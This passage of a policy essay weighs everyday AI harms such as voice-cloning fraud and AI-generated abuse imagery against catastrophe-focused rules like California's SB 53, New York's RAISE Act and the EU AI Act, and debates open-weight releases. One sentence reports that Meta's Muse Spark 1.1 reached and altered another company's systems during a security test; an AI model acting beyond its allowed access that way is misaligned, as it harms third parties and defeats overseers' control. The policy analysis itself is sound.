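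The studies they cite give mixed support. On social media, people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it later. Among adolescents, social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. In a four-week experiment with chatbots, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy. In another study, three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world company.

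Gradual effects on individuals are therefore plausible, but none of these studies connects them to weaker institutions, let alone to a collapse. Li and colleagues also write about ordinary chatbot use, rather than criminals or open weights. They argue that such harms are hard to notice, measure and trace to a cause, and that this doesn't make them insignificant. Their argument is a good reason to run longer studies, but it isn't evidence that the unseen harm is large.

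### When investigators have too many reports

Overload is a simpler way for harms to interact, and it is easier to check against records. Suppose a police unit receives 1,000 reports of child abuse imagery a month and has just enough time to investigate them all. Fifty of the reports each lead to a different child who is being abused, and the unit finds all 50. Then the unit starts receiving another 1,000 reports a month, all about AI-generated images that lead to no child in danger, and officers can't tell them from the rest. If they choose reports at random, they will find only about 25 of the 50 children. If the unit could investigate 2,000 reports a month, the extra ones would take up time, but it would still find all 50 children.

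Sorting the reports first reduces the damage. If checking whether an image is AI-generated takes a tenth as long as an investigation, checking all 2,000 reports takes as long as 200 investigations. The unit can then investigate 800 of the original 1,000 reports and find about 40 of the children. (Real police can't simply set AI-generated images aside, because some of the offenders who make them have direct access to the child.)

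Researchers predicted this kind of overload in 2024. NTIA warned that people with open-weight image generators could produce more material than the police could process. NCJA's *Tip Line Overwhelmed by AI-Generated Child Abuse Material* quotes the Stanford researcher Shelby Grossman, who expected realistic AI content to flood the US CyberTipline reporting system and make it harder to identify real children who need rescue.

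By 2026, American investigators were describing something similar. A detective in Portland, Oregon, said his team investigates only "probably 20%" of the tips it receives because it lacks staff, according to Hoodline's *AI-Powered Predators Swamp Portland Cops With Child-Exploitation Tips* (2026). In Massachusetts, bags of phones and hard drives from child exploitation cases have piled up at a State Police facility, according to Boston Globe reporting cited in Hoodline's *Boston Cops Drown in AI-Fueled Flood of Child Sex Abuse Files* (2026). North Dakota's investigators received about 2,700 tips in 2025, a record, and Route Fifty's *AI driving rise in child sexual abuse material cases* (2026) says many of the cases involved AI.

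These accounts are good evidence of overload but poor evidence of its cause, because none of them shows how much of the backlog is due to AI. The commander in North Dakota also cited the national figure of 1.5 million AI-related reports, most of which came from Amazon's scans of its training data.

A change in the law may explain more of the increase. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, US companies must report online enticement, in which someone contacts a child online to commit a sexual offence. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 1.4 million enticement reports, roughly 850,000 (158%) more than in 2024, and attributes the increase partly to the act. By comparison, about 182,000 reports in 2025, less than 1% of all CyberTipline reports, involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse imagery.

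The total number of reports also did not surge as image generators spread. Coffren (2025), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of NCMEC, said that reports fell by 7 million in 2024, even after allowing for a new feature that combines reports of the same viral material. NCMEC attributes the fall to a few platforms reporting less and to encryption that stops companies from seeing what users send, so it doesn't mean there was less abuse.

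The largest surge in AI-related reports came from a precaution and did not require any offender to use an open-weight model. Pfefferkorn calculates that Amazon's AI division filed an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and over 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. According to NCMEC, these reports included neither the file nor its digital fingerprint, so investigators had nothing to follow up.

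Telling AI-generated images from photographs is still a problem. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, based on interviews with 52 people, found that mainstream platforms report abuse imagery without systematically checking whether it is AI-generated. That leaves the checking to NCMEC and the police, although frontline platform staff thought AI-generated abuse imagery was still rare on their platforms. The IWF says its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim.

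BBC News' *AI puts real child sex victims at risk, experts say* (2025) reported the IWF's warning that police could be investigating fake abuse instead of real abuse. None of these sources identifies a child whom police failed to find for that reason. Such a case would be hard to discover, because nobody knows what the uninvestigated tips contain.

### How would we recognise a tipping point?

Overload can make harm jump suddenly, but the harm doesn't necessarily keep growing by itself. In the example without sorting, the first 1,000 extra reports reduce the number of children found from 50 to 25, and the next 1,000 reduce it only to about 17. A tipping point requires damage that causes more damage, which could happen if offenders noticed that police rarely investigate and committed more crimes as a result, adding to the backlog. To show this, researchers would need to find that offending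 rises after investigation rates fall, ideally by comparing places with similar internet use but different backlogs.

Early data may not show whether damage is weakening a society's ability to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 6 a year and rebuilds 5. It still has 63 points after 37 years. A second society starts at the same level and also loses 6 points a year, but it regains 5% of its remaining resilience each year, so it rebuilds less as it weakens. It too regains 5 points in the first year, but it has nothing left after 37 years. Yet after five years the two societies have 95 and 94.5 points, a difference too small for any realistic survey to detect. If the yearly damage were 4 points instead of 6, neither society would decline.

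A rising number of incidents therefore can't show that a tipping point is near. We would also need to know how quickly people repair the damage. Ecologists who study sudden changes in lakes and grasslands look for slower recovery after small disturbances. Here, that might mean a police unit takes longer to clear its backlog after each surge, or bank customers take longer to trust genuine calls again after each wave of scams. The FBI and the IWF count incidents rather than measure recovery. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to monitor such thresholds but doesn't say where they lie or which signals would give early warning.

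### Adaptation and the part open weights play

Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but assumes that fragility increases overall. People's responses to everyday harms give some reason to doubt this. A bank that delays an unusually large transfer can, like a mail filter, stop a scam regardless of which model wrote the messages. Someone who knows about voice cloning may hang up on a caller who sounds like a relative and call that relative back.

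Investigators also adapt. Once NCMEC staff have labelled a file, software recognises later copies. This saves a lot of work, because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. NCMEC says that Amazon's AI division and xAI were sending much more useful reports by early 2026.

But image generators weaken this defence. A newly generated picture matches nothing on file, so someone has to review it. An offender who generates a thousand new images can create far more work than one who shares an old photograph a thousand times. Public awareness can also backfire, because a real offender can claim that genuine footage is fake, which the IWF calls the "liars' dividend".

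Open weights probably contribute to the extra work, because they are closely linked to abuse imagery. The IWF thinks the spread of open-source video generators may have contributed to the rise in abuse videos in 2025, though it adds that the count also depends on where its analysts look. Open weights are much less closely linked to Kasirzadeh's wider scenario. Governments can use closed models for mass surveillance, and companies can use them to automate jobs. In the scenario, a handful of companies also control most AI and make inequality worse, and withholding weights might aggravate that problem. Open weights could matter more for the scenario's other dangers, such as bioterrorism, but those are already catastrophic risks.

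The accumulative hypothesis adds a reason for caution about open weights. If nobody knows where the threshold for catastrophe lies, being able to reverse a release when warning signs appear is valuable, and a developer can withdraw a closed model but not every copy of an open-weight one. This reason is strongest where removing the model would quickly reduce the harm, as it might for a video generator that produces much of the new material investigators have to review. It is weaker for a text model, because scammers could switch to another one and people who had stopped trusting the news would not regain that trust just because the model was gone.

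## Why do most rules count only catastrophic harm?

Most government rules for advanced AI target disasters that would kill many people or destroy a great deal of property at once. They usually don't cover everyday fraud or abuse imagery, however large the total harm. In the United States, this is mainly because lawmakers measure the harm from each incident separately. California's definition of catastrophe has become the American model. New York has adopted it, and members of Congress have put it in a bill.

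### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of a developer's duties depend on the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster meeting all the conditions below. The right-hand column applies these conditions to the AI-related fraud that victims reported to the FBI in 2025.

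| Condition in SB 53 | Did the reported fraud meet it? |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No, but $893 million is close |
| All of the harm comes from a single incident | No: there were 22,364 complaints, with an average loss of about $40,000 |
| The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escapes control | Probably not in most cases, because people run the scams |
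| The developer used more than 10^26 operations to train the model | Unknown, because the FBI doesn't record the model |

A 12% rise would take the scam losses past $1 billion, but even $10 billion in total wouldn't count, because the $1 billion limit applies to a single incident. At the average loss, one incident would need 25,000 victims to reach it. The theft also doesn't count as the model's own unsupervised conduct, because a scammer who uses a model to write messages is overseeing it.

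Fraud can count under the definition, because the list of crimes includes theft by false pretences. If an unsupervised AI agent tricked a bank into sending it $1.2 billion in one transfer, the loss would count.

Abuse imagery is even further from qualifying. Making it isn't on the list of crimes, and its victims mostly don't lose property or suffer injury in the usual sense. The image generators people use are also trained with too little computing to qualify. Stability AI reported using about 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips for the first Stable Diffusion models. Even at the chips' full advertised speed, that comes to less than 2 × 10^23 operations, at most 1/500 of California's threshold.

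SB 53 also contains a version of the marginal-risk test. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). So a developer can't defend a dangerous release by pointing out that earlier AI models already give the same instructions. This prevents each release from raising the baseline for the next, but only for information and only for catastrophic risks.

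A developer can still release a model that poses a catastrophic risk under this definition. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These duties apply to open-weight models too, because "deploying" a model includes letting others modify or copy it.

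The closest thing to a restriction in SB 53 is its requirement that large companies follow their own frameworks. If a company promised to withhold weights above some level of danger and then published them anyway, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that never made the promise would not face this penalty for publishing.

### The deleted "scheme, or course of conduct"

Legislators limited the definition to one incident late in the process. In July 2025, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the wording as a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported the same phrase when the draft came out. The narrower wording appears in *SB 53* (2025), the committee's September analysis of the final bill.

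Suppose a gang uses one frontier model to defraud 30,000 people of $40,000 each, $1.2 billion in all. Under the July draft, the state could have argued that this was a single scheme. Under the enacted law, it would have to argue that 30,000 thefts over many months were a single incident, which is much harder. The deletion probably made no difference to harm like that in the FBI's total, because thousands of unrelated scammers don't share a scheme.

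The legislators also narrowed the test for theft. The July draft counted a theft if the model acted with "limited human intervention", but the enacted law counts one only if the model acted with no meaningful human involvement. A gang that let the model hold the conversations and stepped in only to collect the money might have met the earlier test. The legislators did widen the definition by lowering the threshold for deaths or serious injuries from more than 100 to more than 50.

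According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed several definitions to answer opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave no specific reason for deleting these words. It knew about everyday harms, because it listed deepfake pornography and voice-cloning scams among the malicious uses of AI.

The committee defended its choice of which conduct to list by pointing to marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. The governor's expert group had advised legislators to focus on this kind of risk. The committee reasoned that building a biological weapon or launching a large cyberattack used to require an expert. But making a convincing fake nude of a classmate also used to require skill, so this argument doesn't explain why abuse imagery is missing from the list.

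### Which rules could stop a release?

SB 53 replaced a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, or something comparably grave.

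New York also began with a ban. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The harm could be spread over several incidents, but it had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that the model committed with no meaningful human intervention, so a scam run by people would not have counted.

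Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed New York's ban as a key difference from California's bill. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the ban with disclosure duties and uses California's definition, including its reference to a single incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

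The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, also used California's numbers in its July 2026 text. It gives publishing a model's weights as one example of a change that could require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Mitigation would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This comparison is lopsided because it counts all of the benefits but only the catastrophic harms. If a text model saved millions of people a few minutes each but also contributed heavily to fraud, the comparison would include the saved time but not the fraud.

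The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, with no minimum number of deaths. The definition includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers who publish models under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply some of the technical documentation that others must, unless the model is classed as a systemic risk.

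In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. An appendix also gives child abuse material and intimate images made without consent as examples of risks to consider, which makes the code broader than the American laws. But the code applies only to the largest models, so it doesn't cover most of the image generators used to make this material. Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model under the act, though a recall can't remove copies from people's own computers.

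OpenAI moved in the other direction in its safety framework of April 2025. The 2023 version had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The new one tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other means, such as usage rules and investigations of misuse, but neither works well for a downloaded model. OpenAI also set a far higher bar than California, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

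| Rule | Smallest harm it targets | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million | Would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (replaced) | 100 people or $1 billion | Banned deployment if the risk was unreasonable |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident | Disclosure and incident reports, no ban |
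| EU AI Act and code | No fixed number | Assessment and mitigation; the Commission can restrict a model |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI decides, under its own rules |

### The open-weights dispute of 2026

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes how the US administration considered acting against open models in July 2026, including through sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of more advanced ones. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a public letter against restrictions, and Google and OpenAI signed it later after initially abstaining.

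Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that open weights increase competition, let customers keep control of their data, and give defenders of computer systems the same tools as attackers. It calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The letter doesn't mention fraud or abuse imagery, though abuse imagery is probably the best-demonstrated harm from open weights. Black Forest Labs, which signed the letter, makes Flux, an image generator that people have often adapted to imitate real women.

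Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wanted mandatory tests for cyber and biological risks and for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The tests would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones. Amodei disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He argued that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

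Both sides have money at stake. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed models from competition. Many of the signatories sell chips or computing power, or publish open models. These interests don't prove either side's arguments wrong, but they may help explain why the debate was mostly about the most powerful models, which compete for the largest customers. Amodei's tests would not measure how readily a model makes sexual images of a real person, and his exemption would probably cover the small generators people use to make them.

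On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for reviewing new models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of which it clearly defined. Developers could voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days. The framework explicitly ruled out any reading that would restrict open models after release. The White House did not plan to publish it, so these details come from people who attended the briefings. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) cites a source who gave a similar account.

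The exclusion may not last, since officials told companies that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that an open model might face review if its capabilities jumped. Reviewing Chinese models would be harder, because their developers have little reason to volunteer. A policy consultant said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

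MacCarthy (2026) criticized the exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, using Meta as an example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached and altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2 from testing because of that plan. He also argues that governments should ban open models that fail their tests. He says model hosts and cloud companies would have to obey a ban, which would keep most people from using the model even if a few criminals still found copies.

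MacCarthy refers to the risks of "ordinary use", which could include fraud, but his examples are cyberattacks, a pandemic virus and loss of control. He mentions child abuse networks and scam centres only as problems on which American and Chinese police already cooperate. So the letter, Anthropic's proposal, the White House framework and its critic all largely omitted everyday harms. A model could pass every test they discussed and still be the best tool available for making abuse imagery.

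### Do permanence and the chance to learn justify a threshold?

Defenders of a catastrophic threshold often argue that some losses, such as deaths in a pandemic, are permanent, while a bank can sometimes refund a scam. But many everyday harms are permanent too. A fake sexual image may circulate for the rest of the victim's life, and a scammer abroad rarely returns the money. Releasing an image generator is also as irreversible as releasing a model that helps make viruses. Permanence therefore supports a threshold only if it means damage from which society as a whole can't recover, and California's threshold of 50 casualties is far below that.

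A better argument is that people can learn from small harms, as banks do when they add checks after a new scam, but can't treat a pandemic as a trial run. Similarly, one of the criteria for tracking a risk in OpenAI's 2025 framework was that the harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy.

This argument also supports a higher threshold than California's. A plane crash can kill far more than 50 people, yet investigators have learned from crashes for decades and made flying much safer. Learning from a disaster is hopeless only when the first one is too large to survive or destroys the institutions that would respond.

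Learning from moderate harms also helps only if developers can act on what they learn, and the developer of an open-weight model can apply it only to the next release. Meanwhile, the harms fall on people who never agreed to the experiment. The chance to learn is therefore a weaker reason to ignore moderate harms from open-weight models than from closed ones.

Some defenders add that a company can't compensate for losses larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it careful enough. This could justify special rules for enormous disasters. But a company with billions in revenue might be able to pay $1 billion, and even a $40,000 loss can go uncompensated if the scammer responsible has no traceable assets.

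### Is a catastrophic threshold easier to apply?

Legislators also need rules that officials can administer. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which developers it covers. According to AGORA's copy of the law, reviewers should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply. The amount of computing fits these criteria well because developers plan it in advance. The amount of fraud a model causes would be a poor basis for a rule, since nobody can know it before release and the FBI's complaints don't record it afterwards.

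This is a good argument for using computing power to decide who must do the paperwork, but a less convincing one for the harm threshold. A developer has to judge whether there is a "foreseeable and material" risk of a disaster that has never happened, which is hardly simpler than counting the abuse models on Civitai. Outsiders can also check those counts, but they often can't check a company's estimate of the chance that its model will help a terrorist.

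Size is also a poor guide to danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. Business groups that opposed SB 53 made the same complaint about its revenue test, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Both objections were about catastrophic harm, but they are much stronger for abuse imagery, which people already make with small models.

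EU law lets regulators consider how many people and businesses use a model, as well as how much computing went into it, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The number of users is a better guide to diffuse harm than computing is, because the number of victims depends partly on how many people use the model. But nobody registers to use a downloaded model, so regulators would have to rely on download counts, which show interest in a model more reliably than use of it.

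Critics of restriction also object to thresholds. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, describes a "regulatory cliff" in which small models are exempt, but the developer of an open model that crosses the threshold may face uncertain liability for what strangers do with it. A company that runs a closed model can comply much more easily because it can monitor its users. The commentary recommends allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only on evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence.

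That standard could favour action on everyday harms. The commentary argues that the evidence for AI-enabled pandemics and loss of control is speculative. There is much firmer evidence that people use open-weight image generators to make abuse imagery. If confidence in the evidence matters as much as the size of the harm, a rule that covers only catastrophes leaves out the best-documented cases. This doesn't show that withholding weights is the right remedy, and the commentary would try less burdensome ones first.

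The most sensible defence of a threshold is that a law on catastrophic risk doesn't have to cover fraud if other laws do. In the same week that California's July draft appeared, MultiState reported new state laws against sexual deepfakes and a Pennsylvania law that makes digital forgery a crime when someone intends to defraud. On this view, SB 53 doesn't count small harms because it was never meant to deal with them. The threshold becomes a mistake if people read it as covering every harm that could justify restricting a release.

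### How industrial regulators weigh large accidents

Regulators of chemical plants and dams have a way to treat large accidents as especially serious without ignoring small ones. They estimate F(N), the number of accidents per year that kill at least N people, and compare it with a limit:

*F(N) ≤ C / N^a*

C is the highest frequency the regulator will accept for accidents that kill anyone at all. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a plant as intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000. With *a* = 1, this corresponds to C = 0.01. The table shows the limits for that C and two values of *a*:

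| Accidents that kill at least | Limit with a = 1 | Limit with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | once in 100 years | once in 100 years |
| 10 people | once in 1,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 50 people | once in 5,000 years | once in 250,000 years |
| 100 people | once in 10,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

With *a* = 1, accidents that kill at least 100 people must be 100 times rarer than accidents that kill at least one. This gives roughly equal weight to one large accident and many small ones with the same total deaths. With *a* = 2, accidents that kill at least 100 must be 10,000 times rarer, so large accidents get much more weight. Dutch regulators have used *a* = 2 for plants that handle dangerous substances.

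Large accidents get extra weight partly because they can overwhelm the hospitals and officials who would deal with a small one. One objection is that each victim loses just as much either way. The statisticians Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander also showed in 1997 that such limits can produce inconsistent decisions. A plant that slightly exceeds the limit at one point fails, even if it would kill fewer people on average than one that stays just below it everywhere.

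Small accidents still count whichever exponent is used. The Dutch limit on large accidents starts at ten deaths, but a separate rule limits the yearly risk of death for anyone living near a plant to 1 in a million. SB 53 has no equivalent of either limit for incidents below its threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk could cover one incident that killed 51 people but would not cover a thousand incidents that each killed 50.

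The same formula works for money. Suppose society will accept an AI fraud of $1 billion or more at most once in 1,000 years. A $40,000 loss is 25,000 times smaller, so with *a* = 1, society would accept frauds of at least that size 25,000 times as often, or 25 times a year. With *a* = 2, it would accept them 625 million times as often, or 625,000 times a year.

If a tenth of the 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI involved losses of $40,000 or more, there were about 2,200 such frauds in 2025. That is almost 90 times the limit with *a* = 1 but less than 1% of the limit with *a* = 2. If open-weight models played a part in only one in twenty, the roughly 110 cases would still exceed the limit with *a* = 1. So whether this much fraud is tolerable depends less on the missing data about models than on a moral choice about how much worse one huge loss is than many moderate ones with the same total.

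## How well does regulating harmful use work?

A law on catastrophic risk can reasonably leave out fraud and abuse imagery if other laws deal with them. Most of those laws are use-based. They punish the person who commits the harmful act, or impose duties on the app, platform, phone company or bank it passes through, but do not restrict the publication of models. Many took effect only in 2024 or later, so their track record is short.

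### The argument from context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, where attackers use what it produces. They reason that harm depends on context, which the model usually lacks. In their example, a criminal scans social media profiles, picks out an employee who has posted personal details, gets a model to write that person a persuasive email, uses the email to steal a password, and then breaks into accounts. Scanning profiles and writing a persuasive email aren't malicious by themselves. The model that writes the email can't tell marketing from phishing, because the plan exists only in the criminal's software. A developer could make the model refuse to write any persuasive emails, but that would also block honest salespeople.

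Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to improve mail filters, browser protections and staff training. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* also recommends dealing with the effects of misuse, because guardrails on hosted models are only modestly effective and skilled users can switch to open models. But if those guardrails have some effect and open weights let users avoid them, publishing weights does some harm, even if downstream defences are the best response to it.

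The argument that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse is strong for text but much weaker for images. A model needs no further context to recognise that a request to undress the girl in a school photograph is harmful. It can't know whether an adult in a photograph has consented, but a developer who blocks all such requests inconveniences few people. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that training a model to refuse can "create friction against casual threat actors". Teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates are mostly casual, but an altered open-weight model creates no such friction.

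*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, calls a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Measures with more of these features need stronger justification. One of the paper's examples is a US bill introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online, while the version that passed applied to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions.

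By this test, an ordinary statute restricting image generators because of abuse imagery would be less extraordinary than an emergency order restricting text models for fear of a pandemic. The harm is well documented and the legislature would have followed its normal process, although the statute would still burden developers and users who had done nothing wrong. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, similarly argues that the original essay doesn't count against laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

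Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done an "underwhelming" job of building the defences they recommend. Those defences require many agencies and companies to act together, whereas a government can restrict a release with a single order. A fair comparison of the two approaches therefore has to use the downstream rules governments have enforced.

### When should the law wait for harm?

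*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways to control risky activities. Under liability, people may take the risk but must pay for any harm afterwards, and the prospect of paying makes them careful. Under safety regulation, an authority sets requirements in advance. The paper identifies four factors that determine which is better.

Four factors affect whether liability for harm works better than regulation in advance. Liability has the advantage when the people who run an activity understand its risks and benefits better than the authority does, because it leaves the decision to them. It deters people less when they can't pay for the harm they cause, since someone who owns $10,000 loses no more by causing $1 million of harm than by causing $10,000. It also deters less when injurers can escape suit, either because victims don't know who harmed them or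 because each lost too little to hire a lawyer. Administrative cost favors liability, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to check everyone, including the many who would never have caused harm.

These factors give different results for a scammer, a company that makes an app for undressing photographs, and the developer of an open-weight model:

| Factor | Scammer | Maker of an undressing app | Developer of an open-weight model |
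|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows exactly what the messages are for | Knows what the app is for, as does anyone who reads its advertisements | Knows the model's abilities better than a regulator, but not who will download it |
| Ability to pay | Often poor, or hides the money | Varies, and a small firm can close and reopen under another name | Can often pay for one fraud, but not for a pandemic |
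| Chance of escaping suit | High, because many scammers are anonymous or abroad | Moderate, because the app needs a website and a way to take payment | High for everyday harms, because victims rarely know which model was used |
| Administrative cost | High for courts, with an investigation for each offender | Lower, because there are far fewer apps than users | Low for a regulator with few developers to check, but lawful users bear the cost of a restriction |

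Criminal law also acts mostly after the harm, though the threat of prison can deter a scammer who has no money to pay damages. Prosecution still depends on finding the scammer.

Both the chance of escape and the inability to pay reduce what an injurer can expect to lose:

*expected payment = chance of having to pay × the smaller of the harm and the injurer's assets*

Suppose a company could spend $5 million on a precaution that prevents $20 million of harm to 400,000 people, or $50 each. Society would gain from the precaution, but if only 1% of the victims ever make the company pay, the company would save just $200,000 by taking it, so it won't. Now suppose another company, worth $10 billion, could spend $50 million to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion. The precaution prevents $100 million of expected damage, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so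 it won't take the precaution either, because its own expected saving is only $10 million.

Two problems with lawsuits can therefore justify making rules in advance. People who cause everyday harms escape being sued, and those who cause catastrophes can't pay for the damage. A legislature that makes such rules only for catastrophes addresses only the second problem.

A reason to set a rule in advance isn't necessarily a reason to withhold weights, because the rule could apply to a bank or an app instead. The knowledge factor also counts against restricting a text model because of fraud, since a regulator can't easily predict which model scammers will find useful, whereas the purpose of an undressing app is far easier to see. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally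 best, because each works in some cases where the other fails.

### The first sentence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are photographs or AI-generated. In September 2026 the first man convicted under it, James Strahler of Ohio, was sentenced to 15 years. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that Strahler had created more than 700 images of real and animated people and posted them to a website for child sexual abuse material. He had also threatened women he knew and sent fake sexual images of them.

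The sentence is heavy, but it came late. Police first charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025 and released him, and he kept harassing his victims. Police brought more misdemeanour charges in April and turned the case over to the FBI after more women complained in June. By the time he was sentenced, his images had long been online.

Some of this delay may not recur. Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes, and the federal act was signed only after Strahler's first arrest, so prosecutors could use it sooner against a similar offender today. But Strahler had called and texted his victims, which gave investigators leads. Someone who posts images from an anonymous account and never contacts the victim is much harder to find. Experts in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute.

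The case also shows an advantage of punishing harmful use. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. If one developer had withheld its model, he would still have had many others. Prosecutors could convict him of publishing the images without identifying which model made each one. But he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, so the 15 years don't measure the effect of the new act alone.

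### Removal within 48 hours

The act also requires online platforms to remove intimate images on request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. According to the FTC (2026), a platform must give people a way to request removal, and must take down the image and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request. The agency wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of this duty. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), it has since asked victims to report platforms that miss the deadline.

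The victim has to find the image and request its removal, and 48 hours is a long time to wait for removal in a school, where a picture can reach every classmate in an afternoon. Removal still helps, since the image might otherwise circulate for years. But the duty to remove copies covers only identical ones. Someone with an image generator can make a new picture of the same person in seconds, and the victim then has to find that one and make another request.

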